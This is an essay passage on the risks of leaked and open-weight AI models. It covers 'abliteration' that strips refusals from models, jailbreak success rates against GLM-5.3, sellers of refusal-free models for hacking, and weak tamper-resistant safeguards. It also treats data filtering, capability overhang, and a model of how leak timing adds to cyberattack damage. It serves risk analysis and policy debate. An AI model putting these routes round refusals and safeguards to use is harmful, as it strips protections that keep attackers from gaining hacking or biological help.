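A model's refusals stay in the weights until the holder removes them, which can be done with further training. A second method became popular after Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal activity can determine whether it refuses. Removing that part made the model much more willing to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. People call models altered this way "abliterated".

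Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the altered model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Removing the refusals was hardly necessary, because in separate simulated tests Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. Some of the protection on Anthropic's models also presumably came from filters on its servers, which a leaked copy would lack.

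Most people who want an altered model can download one someone else has made. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", the last after a popular tool for removing refusals. These were about 0.2% of the site's public models. *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) reports a September count of 8,159 models with "abliterated" in their names, but the two counts used different methods, so they can't be compared to measure growth. Both probably include many small models and several versions of the same model, so they can't be used to tell how many could help with a serious attack.

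Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that a user called Audnai had made and advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same user stayed on the site, and Audnai claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the Heretic tool, says that removing refusals merely makes a model answer questions and does not make it a weapon. That is true of most uses, but a criminal can use the same file as effectively as a security tester can, and a site that judges models by their descriptions will mostly catch uploaders careless enough to advertise a harmful purpose.

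Some businesses sell such models openly. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) describes Abliteration, a start-up that sells a version of GLM-5.3 for hacking tests and other work that mainstream models refuse. The company says the model still won't write sexual material about children or text about self-harm, so the seller can choose to keep some refusals. According to the article, no US federal policy requires AI developers to build in particular safeguards.

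### Safeguards that resist alteration

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, March 2026) reviews attempts to make refusals and other limits survive further training. Ordinary methods of making a model refuse, or forget what it has learned, fail within dozens of training steps (small corrections to the weights). Designers of tougher defences often report that they survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred steps, and the more durable ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

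Several hundred steps take little work. Casper and colleagues note that even a few thousand may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A trillion-weight model would cost more to retrain, but renting two servers for a whole day costs at most about $2,400 at the H200 prices given earlier. That may deter a curious hobbyist, but it would not deter a criminal gang that can pay for a server every month.

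Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, since no prompt can make a model reveal what it never learned. Several groups have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology this way. One group's filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another group found that filtering did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the results seem to depend heavily on the details.

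The method works better for whole scientific fields than for habits such as refusing. It also works better for biology than for hacking, because attacking a program takes much the same knowledge as defending it. Even without further training, a model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.

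Data filtering could make the marginal hazard of a leaked closed model last longer than the usual delay before open models catch up. The developer of an open-weight model has a good reason to leave dangerous biology out of the training data, because it can't control what users do. The developer of a closed model may keep that knowledge in for legitimate biologists and rely on filters and account checks to stop everyone else. If the weights leak, whoever has them can use the knowledge without those safeguards. An open model might then match the leaked one on every general test and still be no substitute for it in this field.

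### Why danger can grow with age

People often get better performance from a model than its developer measured. Casper and colleagues mention cases in which a little further training, or having a model work through a problem repeatedly, raised its ability well above the advertised level. They call existing ability that nobody has yet brought out "capability overhang". Someone who judges a leaked model by its scores on the day of the leak may therefore underestimate it.

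Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox experiment, including the cost of building a realistic test environment and trying things out. After that, each new version of Firefox cost about $1,000 to attack. If someone published a good set-up like this, later users of the same weights could skip most of the initial expense.

Better programs for directing agents also make leaked weights more dangerous. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries that criminals could run teams of hacking agents on their own machines and check on them only now and then. Saxe considers a privately run open model a more urgent concern than Mythos because no provider is watching it. Leaked weights would give an attacker the same advantage, and cheaper hardware lets more people run them.

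### Why danger can shrink with age

Unless someone trains it further, a leaked model has no information about programs written or changed after its training, so its advice on breaking into systems will gradually become less accurate. This is only partial protection, because the holder can give the model up-to-date manuals and code, just as the researchers gave a textbook to the model without biological knowledge.

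Better defences probably matter more. Defenders can use newer models to look for flaws in their software, so an old leaked model may find only flaws they have already fixed. They can also use open models, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after the attack on its systems, but most employers would forbid them from using a leaked closed model.

The same leaked weights could become less dangerous in one field and more dangerous in another, depending on whether the targets get repaired. Suppose a leaked model succeeds in 12% of its attempts on vulnerable systems, as GLM-5.3 did in the Chrome test. The other figures in this example are invented. Better supporting software doubles the success rate to 24% within a year, but half of the remaining vulnerable systems are repaired every six months, so only a quarter are still vulnerable by then. The success rate against all the original targets has therefore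 fallen from 12% to 24% × 0.25, or 6%. In biology, where there are no such repairs, the same improvement in software would double the danger.

### What a leak adds, and when

Many people who study open models think a leak should be judged by what it adds to existing tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that, even without models like Mythos, researchers could already find many of the flaws those models were finding. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, went further in the autumn, arguing that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought the release would have accelerated an existing rise in security incidents. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

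Others had expected much worse. In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Anthropic had warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences.

The experience with GLM-5.3 doesn't settle what a leak in April would have done. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months and had found more than 10,000 flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before defenders had done any of that work. People who worry most about leaks argue that a leaked model does the most harm in the months before others catch up, because its holders can then do things that defenders have not prepared for.

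The repair formula gives an idea of how much those months matter. Suppose that repairs begin in April, that each month's damage is proportional to the share of flaws still open, and that attackers would get an equally capable free model five months later even without a leak. A leak in April lets them start five months earlier.

| Time to repair half of the remaining flaws | Share of the damage that falls in the first five months | Total damage compared with no leak |
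|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 82% | 5.7 times as much |
| 12 months | 25% | 1.3 times as much |

When defenders repair flaws quickly, the leak does most of the harm, because they would otherwise have been nearly ready for the free model. If repairs are slow, the leak mainly brings forward harm that the free model would have made possible anyway, which is close to Lambert's view. The calculation leaves out new flaws and assumes that attackers work at a steady rate, but it suggests that the two camps may be thinking of different targets. A leak would make a large difference to attacks on browsers and cloud services, and a smaller one to attacks on old equipment that nobody updates.

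Lambert had become less confident by the end of October, after a run of serious flaws in widely used software that people had begun to call "Black October". He still largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was nervous about it, and that "fine" understated the costly change the software industry was facing. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because each one means that somebody found a dangerous flaw but also that defenders now know about it. Lambert added that an attack like the one on Firefox needs several things to go right, including getting people to visit the page.

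Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in July that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors cannot succeed, and that governments should put more effort into securing government and private systems. That is probably right as a long-term policy, because open models eventually match the ability of any leaked one. It is a weaker argument against trying to delay a leak, because defences take time to build. A delay of a few months lets defenders repair many software flaws, but it would achieve much less in biology, where laboratories, stockpiles and systems for checking DNA orders can take years to build.
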